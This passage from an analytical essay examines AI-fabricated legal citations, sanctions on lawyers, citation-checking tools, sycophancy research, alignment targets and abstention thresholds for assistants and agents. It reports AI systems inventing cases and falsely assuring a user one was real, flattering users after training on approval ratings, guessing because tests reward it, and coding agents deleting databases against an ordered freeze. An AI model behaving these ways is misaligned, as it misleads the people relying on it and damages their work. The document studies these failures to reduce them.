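Deadlines remain a common excuse. In May 2026, the lawyer Jason Greaves blamed "tight time constraints" after using Anthropic's Claude to draft a motion that contained invented quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). Shaw and Nave tested time pressure with 485 people, some of whom had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit made people less accurate overall, but those who consulted a chatbot that was wrong followed it about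 as often with the limit (72 per cent) as without it (75 per cent). Deadlines may matter more in legal work, where reading a case takes much longer than rethinking a puzzle.

Lawyers who repeat the error after being fined for it are better evidence against deterrence. In early 2025, Judge Kai Scott fined Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, $2,500 over two AI-written motions and ordered him to take legal education courses. On 20 February 2026, Rajan filed another brief in the same case with six false citations, including one to a case that did not exist. Scott fined him $5,000 in April. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) reports that he had asked for a $950 penalty because he had already paid more than $73,500 in sanctions, apparently mostly for other misconduct.

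Rajan told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief*, 2026) that he was short of time and had asked one chatbot to write the brief and another to verify the citations. The first fine may therefore have made him more cautious, but he still didn't look up the cases. He said he deserved the second fine and predicted that such sanctions would not deter everyone.

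Other repeat cases are less clear. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* lists a second sanction, in May 2026, in the Colorado case *Coomer v. Lindell*. The judge had fined the lawyers in July 2025 over nearly thirty defective citations. The later error was a real case attributed to the wrong court, and the judge doubted that human error alone explained it. A Connecticut lawyer also received a second sanction, but Sawicki's *Conn. Atty Sanctioned For Another Case Of AI Misuse* (2026) reports that both faulty filings dated from June, so the lawyer may have made the second mistake before being punished for the first.

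Few of the lawyers Pfefferkorn studied appeared in more than one case. This is consistent with most lawyers learning from a sanction, but many of the cases were recent, and a second offence could have gone unnoticed. A fine may also deter the lawyer who pays it more than the thousands who only read about it.

### Cheaper checks

Making checks cheaper could get people to check when it would otherwise take a very large fine. In the earlier example of a brief with 20 citations, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being fake, checking by hand costs $500 and the lawyer's expected loss is $99. Suppose a nearly free tool catches 80 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags one real citation in 20. The lawyer then looks up about one citation by hand, at a cost of $25, and avoids about $79 of expected loss, so checking is worthwhile even if the fine stays the same.

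Current tools can do much of this for cases that don't exist. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 passages, 1,000 of them from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, and inserted errors into 500 of the brief passages. They then gave AI agents access to the web and to CourtListener, Free Law Project's free database of American court decisions. Some of the errors were invented citations, and others were citations that belonged to a different case from the one named. All but one of the models found more than 80 per cent of both.

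False alarms are the main weakness. Across all types of error, an agent running GPT-5 found 84 per cent of the mistakes, but only 41 per cent of its warnings were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found only 63 per cent of the mistakes, but 76 per cent of its warnings were correct. In ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the benchmark, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

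Gaps in free databases cause some of these false alarms. The test contained 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly reports that 9.4 per cent of legal citations were impossible to verify automatically, compared with 0.1 per cent of academic ones. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but a self-represented litigant may not be able to. Canada has a free database with nearly complete coverage of recent decisions, and one tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

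Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder, and many of the court matters that Demir analysed involved real cases that didn't support it. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave fourteen versions of AI models a legal passage and the text of the decision it cited. When Verma replaced the citation with one to an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93 to 100 per cent of the time. When only the page number was wrong, they detected 37 to 61 per cent of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the right topic.

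Models that caught more errors also tended to reject more valid citations. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught just over a third of the wrong pages and flagged 4 per cent of the valid citations, while GPT-4o caught 61 per cent and flagged 35 per cent.

Misstating a ruling is usually a worse mistake than giving the wrong page number. Liu and colleagues tested for both, and GPT-5 found 83 per cent of the misstated rulings but 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers. Newer models have replaced most of those tested in the two benchmarks and may well do better. For now, the evidence supports using AI tools to find invented cases and having a person read the real ones.

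Cost can't fully explain why people skip checks, because anyone could already look up most citations for free. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) offers another explanation, that people copy each other. In its simulation, making checking easier did not reduce users' regret, because they still imitated colleagues who used AI output unchecked. Nearly everyone checked when checks were made visible, while making unchecked use visible had the opposite effect. Imitation is built into the simulation, so the results don't prove that law firms work this way, but they suggest that a firm might gain more from asking everyone to show their checks than from buying a faster tool.

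A court could run an automatic search on every document it receives instead of relying on the filer. Liu and colleagues suggest that court staff could use AI agents to screen filings. Given the false alarms, the court should question the filer about a warning before imposing a penalty.

### Rules that require a check

Judges disagree about whether lawyers need a more specific reminder than Rule 11 of their duty to check. In early 2026, a panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reprimanded a lawyer over an AI-generated filing with seven inaccurate citations and one to a nonexistent case. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that two of the three judges decided against a heavier sanction, partly because their court had not yet addressed the issue. The third, Jane Roth, would have imposed one because lawyers have always had to verify what they file.

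Some courts now ask for more than a signature. Philadelphia's federal court, where Rajan filed his briefs, instructs lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have checked every citation. A Texas rule, still a proposal when Demir described it in October 2026, would require anyone who signs a filing to state that its citations, quotations and accounts of rulings are not fabricated.

California's Court of Appeal went further in *Noland*, saying that the responsible lawyer must have personally read every citation. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot could sincerely sign the Texas statement without opening a single case, but would be lying if they claimed to have read them all.

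Whether such promises change behaviour is as uncertain as the effect of fines. Pfefferkorn observes that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) notes that state supreme courts and bar associations are still issuing new guidelines and amended rules. A certificate can inform lawyers who didn't know the risk, and they can't use ignorance as an excuse later. It does less for a rushed lawyer who signs both the certificate and the brief without thinking.

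A rule could instead require evidence of the check. Roberts mentions a "Hyperlink Rule" as an option for courts. If lawyers had to link every citation to the decision itself, an invented case would have nothing to link to, and the judge could open the real ones immediately. One Texas lawyer in 404 Media's review adopted a stricter rule for his staff after being caught. Anyone who helps draft a document must now give him a printout of each case with the relevant passage marked, which also makes it easier to check whether the case supports the point. Courts that imposed such a rule on self-represented litigants would need to allow for genuine cases that the free databases lack.

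## What a user's real interests are

Users would have less to check if AI systems pointed out which of their own statements to doubt. Whether a system does so depends partly on its alignment target, meaning what its developer has trained it to serve. Training that rewards a system only for following instructions or pleasing people gives it no incentive to add a warning to a confident answer. These seem to be poor targets, since many harmed users asked for the output that hurt them and were glad to get it.

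### One request, four targets

Suppose a lawyer tells an AI system, "write my brief with supporting cases by five o'clock". The system finds six real cases that help a little. It also generates four that fit the argument perfectly, but it can't find them in any court database. What it should hand over depends on which of four things it serves:

| Target | What the lawyer gets at five o'clock |
|---|---|
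| The literal instruction | A brief with supporting cases, and nothing the lawyer didn't ask for |
| The lawyer's approval | A brief with all ten cases and no caveats |
| What the lawyer would want if informed | A weaker brief with six cases, and a note about the other four |
| The lawyer's welfare | Perhaps the same weaker brief, plus advice to stop taking rushed work |

An instruction to include supporting cases arguably rules out the four doubtful ones, because a case that doesn't exist can't support anything. But the lawyer didn't ask to hear about doubts, and the instruction doesn't cover what to do if no real case helps. Schwartz was in roughly that position in *Mata*.

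A user's approval comes too early to be a good guide to their interests. A lawyer reads a brief weeks before the judge does, so a system trained on the lawyer's reaction would learn that citing ten cases is better than citing six.

A lawyer who knew that the four cases were fake, and how judges punish people who cite fake cases, would almost certainly want the shorter brief. On this account, a user's real interests are what they would want from the system if they understood the consequences.

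A user's welfare is what is good for them, whether or not they would want it. It can differ from their wishes even when they know all the facts. A lawyer may work through the night for a client they believe in, knowing it is bad for their health. A system that served the lawyer's informed wishes would help with the brief, while one that served their welfare might tell them to go to bed.

### The argument from harmed users

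The case against instructions and approval can be set out in four steps:

1. The user asked for the output and welcomed it.
2. The output damaged them.
3. They would have rejected it had they known.
4. So a system that serves them must aim at something other than their instructions or approval.

The first step doesn't fit the coding agents. Crane never asked for his database to be deleted, and Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. Both databases would have survived if the agents had strictly obeyed, so those cases show that agents follow instructions badly, which doesn't make instructions a bad target. Even Schwartz didn't get what he asked for, since he requested case law and received invented cases.

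The second step is true but proves little by itself. A fake citation in a draft doesn't harm a lawyer who looks it up. A bad result also doesn't show that the advice was bad when the user received it. A doctor who recommends the best available treatment has served the patient even if the treatment fails.

"Had they known" in the third step could mean knowing that a particular citation was fake, or knowing only how often citations are fake. Nobody would file a citation they knew to be fake, but a lawyer who knew only that one in a thousand was fake might reasonably accept the output, as in the earlier example where checking cost $500 and saved $99. Judging a system by facts it had no way of obtaining would be unfair. A better test is what users would have wanted if they had known everything the system could have shown them, including the limits of its information.

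The most serious objection to the conclusion is that ChatGPT may have had a good goal in *Mata* and failed to achieve it. A doctor who misreads a scan is still trying to heal the patient, and needs to get better at reading scans rather than adopt a different goal. A more accurate model with the same goal would have saved Schwartz from a fine.

One way to answer this is to ask whether a system with the same knowledge but a different target would have replied differently. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT assured him that it was, although it had no means of checking. The correct reply was that it couldn't check, which required no more legal knowledge because it was true whether or not the case existed.

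The bromide case may be another example. If the patient saw an answer like the one his doctors later got, he needed to be asked what the information was for more than he needed better information about chemistry. Judging by its "confession", the PocketOS agent acted on a guess when it could have asked Crane.

Providers already tell their models to be honest, but a published standard is part of the target only if training rewards it. In at least one well-documented case, training rewarded something else, so a defender of the existing targets can't assume that these, too, were failures to meet a sound standard.

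### When users like what harms them

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It can arise because developers train assistants partly on human ratings, which people often give before they know how the advice worked out. Developers typically use these ratings to build a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then train the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly.

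In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' published rules, notes that the result contradicted OpenAI's specification. The objection that the target was sound is therefore correct about OpenAI's written rules, but the company was also training the model for approval.

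Sycophancy continued after that episode. In May 2026, Willison quoted an Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 38 per cent of the conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions and said Claude was less sycophantic overall. Users can't easily look up the right answer on either subject.

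Legal work makes sycophancy harder to recognise, because a lawyer writing a brief wants a one-sided argument. Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, which was a normal request. But he didn't want a one-sided answer about whether the cases existed.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the gap between what users like and what is good for them. The researchers, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

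One of their examples resembles the five o'clock brief. A person who cares about a local forest but is short of time asks an AI system to draft a public comment on plans to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, they have acted against their own values despite understanding the facts and knowing what they cared about.

A transcript rarely shows what a user did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as expressions of regret:

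| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

The rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in the first category. The second and third rates are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The problem was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

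These rates are much lower than Anthropic's figures for sycophancy, mainly because the two studies count different things. An assistant can flatter someone about their relationship without leaving them with a seriously false belief. But when Claude did risk distorting users' beliefs, it most often did so by sycophantically confirming what they already thought. Outright fabrication, the error behind most of the court cases, was rare.

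Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. But they gave one much less often than average when they had acted against their own values.

The difference seems to be whether the users had noticed. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it almost immediately. Sharma and colleagues paraphrase them as saying "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. The low ratings partly reflect the method, since regret was one of the classifier's criteria. The high ratings are more informative because they show that people can be pleased with a conversation that misled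 them. Similarly, a lawyer may be satisfied with a brief full of fake cases until somebody looks them up.

This is good evidence that approval can't be trusted as a measure of a user's interests, but it doesn't show that people prefer harmful answers. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Some people may also want somebody to defer to, and Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself. The data come from one provider, and because the screening removed purely technical uses, the study provides little direct evidence about coding agents.

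Models trained to imitate human preferences may not correct the problem. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and generated 32 replies to each. They then selected the replies that scored highest on a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The prompts were artificial, but because they invited disempowering answers, a preference model that tracked users' interests should have lowered the rate.

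### Why informed preferences may not be enough

If users' approval is unreliable because they lack information, one remedy is to serve the preferences they would have if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts this as a partial solution but argues that preferences are ultimately the wrong target.

Their main reason is that people construct preferences from their values and reasons for acting. The lawyer may prefer ten cases to six because ten look more persuasive, but that preference depends on wanting to win honestly. A system that learns only which brief the lawyer chooses will miss that condition.

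They also argue that the ratings developers collect measure something narrower than what is good for a person. A rater who compares two answers usually judges how well each one follows the instructions. This works for limited tasks, such as planning a trip or solving a maths problem, where people can easily weigh cost against comfort or accuracy against length. It is much less useful for working out how to help somebody over several years.

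Better information can't settle every conflict either. If the lawyer changes their mind after learning that a case is fake, the later preference is clearly the better one to serve. But suppose that after five years of using AI, the lawyer comes to care more about speed than about writing a good brief. The change didn't come from learning a new fact, so neither preference is better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system serving whatever the person currently wants may also push those wants in an undesirable direction. The lawyer would be easier to satisfy if the assistant made them less demanding.

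They instead propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants. It puts the person's values ahead of their immediate requests when the two conflict, and helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It also respects other people.

For a fake citation, this approach leads to the same result as informed preferences, with fewer steps. A good paralegal who can't find a case tells the lawyer because that is part of the job, without first working out what the lawyer would prefer under ideal conditions.

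But the proposal still requires deciding what "good" means, and people disagree about how often an assistant should question its employer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't offer a definitive list of standards because they think the people affected should negotiate one. They also point out that many developers already partly follow the proposal by asking raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, not just whether they like it.

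For most harmed users, informed preferences are enough to identify their real interests. Almost everybody would want to know whether a legal case exists or whether a command will delete the backups, and these are matters of fact. The philosophical objections matter more for long-term advice about relationships, health or careers, where the assistant may influence what the person comes to want.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic aim at

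Two leading providers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and neither provider treats instructions or approval as enough. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

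Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI built the new version on five values and treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation. The other four are limiting harm, honesty, support for people's ability to decide for themselves, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes doing work that people can rely on. Users can ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they seem to want to hear it. Schwartz needed a similar distinction between arguing his side and confirming his cases.

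*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that deals most directly with the four targets. OpenAI writes that a model fails users where they most need it if it follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval". But OpenAI also rejects a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because this risks paternalism. The model should consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked. If someone might later regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but its prediction of their eventual choice doesn't count as their decision.

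OpenAI's target is therefore informed preference with a condition attached, which is that the user has to do the deciding.

Anthropic's document gives more weight to welfare. In its constitution for Claude, as quoted by TechBriefly (2026), Anthropic tells the model to weigh a user's "immediate desires" and wellbeing, and to consider their "long-term flourishing". It also tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want. Anthropic generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). Mowshowitz sees this as the main contrast with OpenAI, whose document still consists of principles and rules of action.

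For the five o'clock brief, both documents support including six cases and a note about the other four. They might differ over a lawyer who asks for a rushed brief every night for months. Anthropic's reference to long-term flourishing gives Claude a direct reason to mention the pattern. OpenAI's value of care covers the circumstances of the people affected, so it might lead its model to mention the pattern too, but the emphasis on intent makes it more natural just to write the brief.

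It is uncertain how much either document changes what users get. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that in more than 220,000 of 300,000 test scenarios, at least two leading models disagreed significantly, and it links strong disagreement to problems in the wording of OpenAI's 2025 Spec. The rewritten version may have fixed some of these problems, but Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

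A provider also has its own interests. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That goal is reasonable, but it can conflict with what helps the user. A general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim, but a lawyer can't use that notice to work out which of ten citations to doubt.

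### Users who accept the risk

An AI system that serves what people would want instead of what they ask for might start to overrule them. Overruling a competent adult's choice for their own good is paternalism, and many people object to it even when the choice is foolish.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to tidy her hobby project without asking permission for each command. She knows that the agent sometimes deletes the wrong files and that she has no backup, but she would rather risk losing the project than approve fifty commands. Because she understands the danger, her actual and informed preferences are the same. A system that serves her informed preferences should therefore do as she asks, while one that serves her welfare might refuse.

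The charge of paternalism therefore applies mainly to systems that aim at the user's welfare. Telling the developer about the missing backup would not override her, because she could still go ahead. Aiming at her informed preferences becomes paternalistic only if the system acts on its own guess about what she would decide after more thought. OpenAI's condition is meant to prevent this, and reviewers can check a transcript to see whether the user heard the concern and answered it.

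Accepting a risk requires knowing about it. A user who clicks through terms containing the words "at your sole risk" is unlikely to have considered bromide poisoning. The man who replaced his salt was deliberately experimenting on himself, but he apparently didn't know what bromide does. To respect his choice, the system would first have had to tell him.

By the time he reached hospital, he could also no longer make the choice. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, in about one in 300 conversations. They argue that for these people, immediate safety should come before empowerment. The case for deferring to the user is strong only while the user can still weigh the risk, and that may be hard for a chatbot to judge from text.

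The developer could also accept the whole risk because the project was her own, but a lawyer can't do the same for a brief. In the earlier example with 20 citations, other people's expected loss from an unchecked brief was about eight times the lawyer's. A lawyer who says "I know some of these may be fake, file it anyway" accepts a small part of the risk and imposes the rest on a client, an opponent and a judge who haven't agreed to it.

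### A lawyer who wants to hide the error

Now suppose the lawyer filed the brief with all ten cases, four of them invented. The judge spotted one of the fakes and fined the lawyer, who then discovered the other three. The lawyer now asks the AI system to write a letter assuring the judge that everything else in the brief is accurate.

A system that aimed to follow the lawyer's instructions or win the lawyer's approval would write the letter well. An informed lawyer would usually want something different, because judges tend to punish a cover-up more heavily than the original mistake. In most cases, then, urging the lawyer to confess would serve the lawyer's own interests.

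The case is harder if the lie would work. Suppose the case is about to settle and nobody is likely to read the brief again. A lawyer who cares only about keeping their licence might understand all the consequences and still want the letter. Refusing to write it would not serve that lawyer's informed preferences, and it is hard to argue that it would serve their welfare.

One reply is that the request may not express the lawyer's values. Jisuh Lee, the Toronto lawyer, said she had lied out of fear and embarrassment, and a person in a panic may ask for something they would be ashamed of a week later. Like the users who regretted their messages, such a lawyer might be grateful for a refusal. But some people lie calmly and never regret it, so a theory that attributes honest values to every user no longer describes what users want.

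Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can justify the refusal without claiming that it benefits the lawyer. On their account, a good assistant promotes a person's interests only within limits, one of which is not harming others. Sharma and colleagues similarly excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they believe an AI system should not empower people to pursue harmful goals.

Honesty therefore serves both the lawyer and other people here. The system helps the lawyer by disclosing that three more cases are fake, because the lawyer can't make a sensible decision without knowing. Its refusal to help deceive the judge protects the court, the client and the opponent, but from the lawyer's point of view it is simply a limit.

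The lawyer might still have agreed to that limit in advance. Lawyers spend most of their careers answering documents that other lawyers wrote, and each of them benefits if their opponents' AI systems won't invent evidence or cover up mistakes. Such an agreement would be close to the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour. The shared benefit gives the lawyer a reason to accept the rule in general, though it is little comfort if they lose their licence because of it.

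The system can refuse to write the letter and still help the lawyer. It could draft a correction, look for real cases to replace the fake ones, and suggest that the lawyer get independent legal advice before sending anything. Refusing also doesn't require it to report the lawyer to the judge.

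## What an assistant should do when its user bears the cost of error

Even an assistant built to serve its user's informed preferences needs a rule for when to answer and when to say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. The right rule depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is far greater in a court filing than in a pub quiz. For agents, which act as well as answer, the rule depends mainly on whether the user can undo the action.

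### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a right answer is worth B to the user, a wrong one costs L, and silence is worth nothing. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, an answer is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than nothing only if:

*p > L / (L + B)*

If a real precedent is worth $200 to a lawyer and a fake one costs the lawyer $10,000, the assistant should offer a case only if it is more than 98 per cent sure the case is real. For a quiz player who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, the assistant needs to be only more than 50 per cent sure of its answer.

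The threshold falls if the user checks. A lawyer who catches nine fakes in ten has an expected loss of $1,000 per fake, so the threshold drops to 83 per cent. Including the $25 cost of each check from the earlier example raises it to 85 per cent.

At 90 per cent confidence, the assistant should give the case to a lawyer who will check it and withhold it from one who won't. An unchecked case loses the lawyer $820 on average, while a checked one gains $55 after the cost of the check. Giving the case with a warning can be better than withholding it, but only if the warning makes the lawyer look it up.

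This calculation counts only the user's own loss. If a fake case also costs other people $40,000, the threshold for the lawyer who doesn't check rises to 99.6 per cent.

The assistant therefore needs to know what the user will do with the answer and whether they will check it, but most users include neither in their question. It can sometimes infer the stakes, for instance from a court's name at the top of a draft, and otherwise it can ask. Current models are not good at noticing what a question leaves out. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context. Only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, and about half of the 471 were wrong.

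### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one that it has rarely seen. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will invent at least about 20 per cent of birthdays at this stage.

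That explains why a model lacks knowledge, but not why it doesn't say so. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on in the second stage. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. If one abstains on the remaining 40 and the other guesses and gets four of them right, the guesser scores 64 to the first model's 60, despite giving 36 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score an honest "I don't know" below an answer containing made-up information.

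"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each test question should state a confidence target, t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is one point at a target of 50 per cent and nine points at 90 per cent, and answering raises the model's expected score only if its confidence is above the target. This is equivalent to the lawyer's rule, with the penalty equal to L divided by B. The penalty would be 50 points for the lawyer who doesn't check and five for the one who catches nine fakes in ten.

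Kalai and colleagues considered matching the penalty for an error to the harm it would likely cause, but rejected this as impractical because the harm depends on the task and the users. Stating a confidence target avoids this problem, because the test only has to measure whether a model becomes more cautious as the target rises. A law firm could then set a target that suits its work. Private users would find this harder, since many of them don't know how much harm an error could do. The man who ate bromide, for example, probably wouldn't have asked for 99 per cent confidence.

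Better reasoning and web search don't remove the incentive to guess. A model that searches and finds nothing still gains by guessing if the test gives no credit for abstaining. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which training models to reason made them 24 per cent worse at abstaining on average.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise guessing. It consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no access to the web or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50 per cent.

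The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of questions a model answered wrongly, divided by the number it answered wrongly, answered partly right or didn't answer. Because this excludes correct answers, a rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

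These differences matter more to some users than to others. The table below converts three models' results into dollars, with each right answer worth $200. The counts for Opus 5.5 follow from its hallucination rate and its overall score of 48.

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 58 | 65 |
| Wrong | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Unanswered or partly right | 50 | 37 | 18 |
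| Value if a wrong answer costs $50 | $9,500 | $11,350 | $12,150 |
| Value if a wrong answer costs $1,000 | $7,600 | $6,600 | −$4,000 |
| Value if a wrong answer costs $10,000 | −$10,400 | −$38,400 | −$157,000 |

Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly, so it best suits a user who loses little from an error. A lawyer who catches nine errors in ten does best with Argon, which answers the fewest correctly but rarely guesses. A lawyer who checks nothing shouldn't rely on any of the three for questions like these.

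The questions are harder than most of what people ask, and a model with a legal database should do much better on case law. The table shows how the models behave by default, without being told that an error might do 50 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A lawyer who told them this might get more caution.

Hallucination rates from different tests aren't comparable. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first reported a rate of 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in its launch post and later changed the figure. Artificial Analysis measured about 50 per cent for the same model.

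### When the right case is missing

Demir tested abstention on a task closer to the lawyer's problem. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from an American court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's ruling removed. The model had to pick the missing description from a list. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the correct description in the list with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of the listed holdings".

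Six ordinary language models picked a ruling anyway on 38 to 86 per cent of these questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did worst.

Demir also tested four "decision models", a type that appeared in September 2026 and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a ruling in 30 per cent of the questions where none was correct. But it also chose "none" in 26 per cent of the questions that did have a correct ruling, while every ordinary model did so in less than 8 per cent.

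Combining the two types worked better than using either alone. Gemini by itself chose a wrong ruling in 18.4 per cent of all questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, the figure fell to 9.4 per cent, and the share of right answers hardly changed. But this made more work for a person, since unnecessary reviews rose from 3 to 12.7 per cent.

By these figures, the second opinion is worthwhile if a wrong citation costs more than about 1.1 times as much as an unnecessary review. If a review costs $25, that threshold is about $28, well below any plausible fine.

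A user can also adjust a decision model by setting how high the probability of "none" must be before the model abstains. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm should make this choice rather than the vendor, because the stakes differ between someone drafting their own first motion and a firm filing an appeal. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times worse than an unnecessary review, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to a person.

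These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the leading models may well abstain more reliably. But the test listed "none" as an option, which a lawyer asking for supporting cases usually doesn't do.

### Actions that can't be undone

A confidence threshold is less useful for an agent that can delete a database. Suppose answering a request for confirmation takes $1 of the user's time and a wrong deletion costs $10,000. If the user would always spot a mistake when asked, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 10,000. No agent can judge its own reliability that finely, so in practice it should ask before every action that can't be undone.

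If there is a separate backup that takes $100 of work to restore, the assistant should ask before the same deletion only if the chance of a mistake exceeds one in 100. Backups therefore reduce interruptions as well as damage.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives an agent instructions that follow this rule. The agent may edit files and run tests freely, but must ask before it deletes files, drops database tables, overwrites shared code or sends messages. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a similar distinction to grade agents. Disclosing an unrequested step and explaining how to reverse it partly excuses the agent, but only if the step is reversible.

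Such rules work only if the agent correctly identifies which actions are irreversible, and the PocketOS agent apparently did not. A narrower token would have stopped that agent anyway, which is why limited permissions are safer than instructions.

A confirmation step outside the model has the same advantage, but many products lack one. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. Either the user's application or the server that provides the tool can ask for confirmation. The paper estimates that 90 per cent of destructive tools, meaning those that can delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, have no server-side confirmation.

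Most applications don't make up for this. Of 25 popular open-source applications, 16 had no approval step by default, nor did any of the 16 software kits that developers use to build agents. One server's tool for deleting a database asks the user to confirm only when the application can pass on the question. Otherwise, it deletes the database without asking. Some developers say openly that they expect the other side to ask for confirmation.

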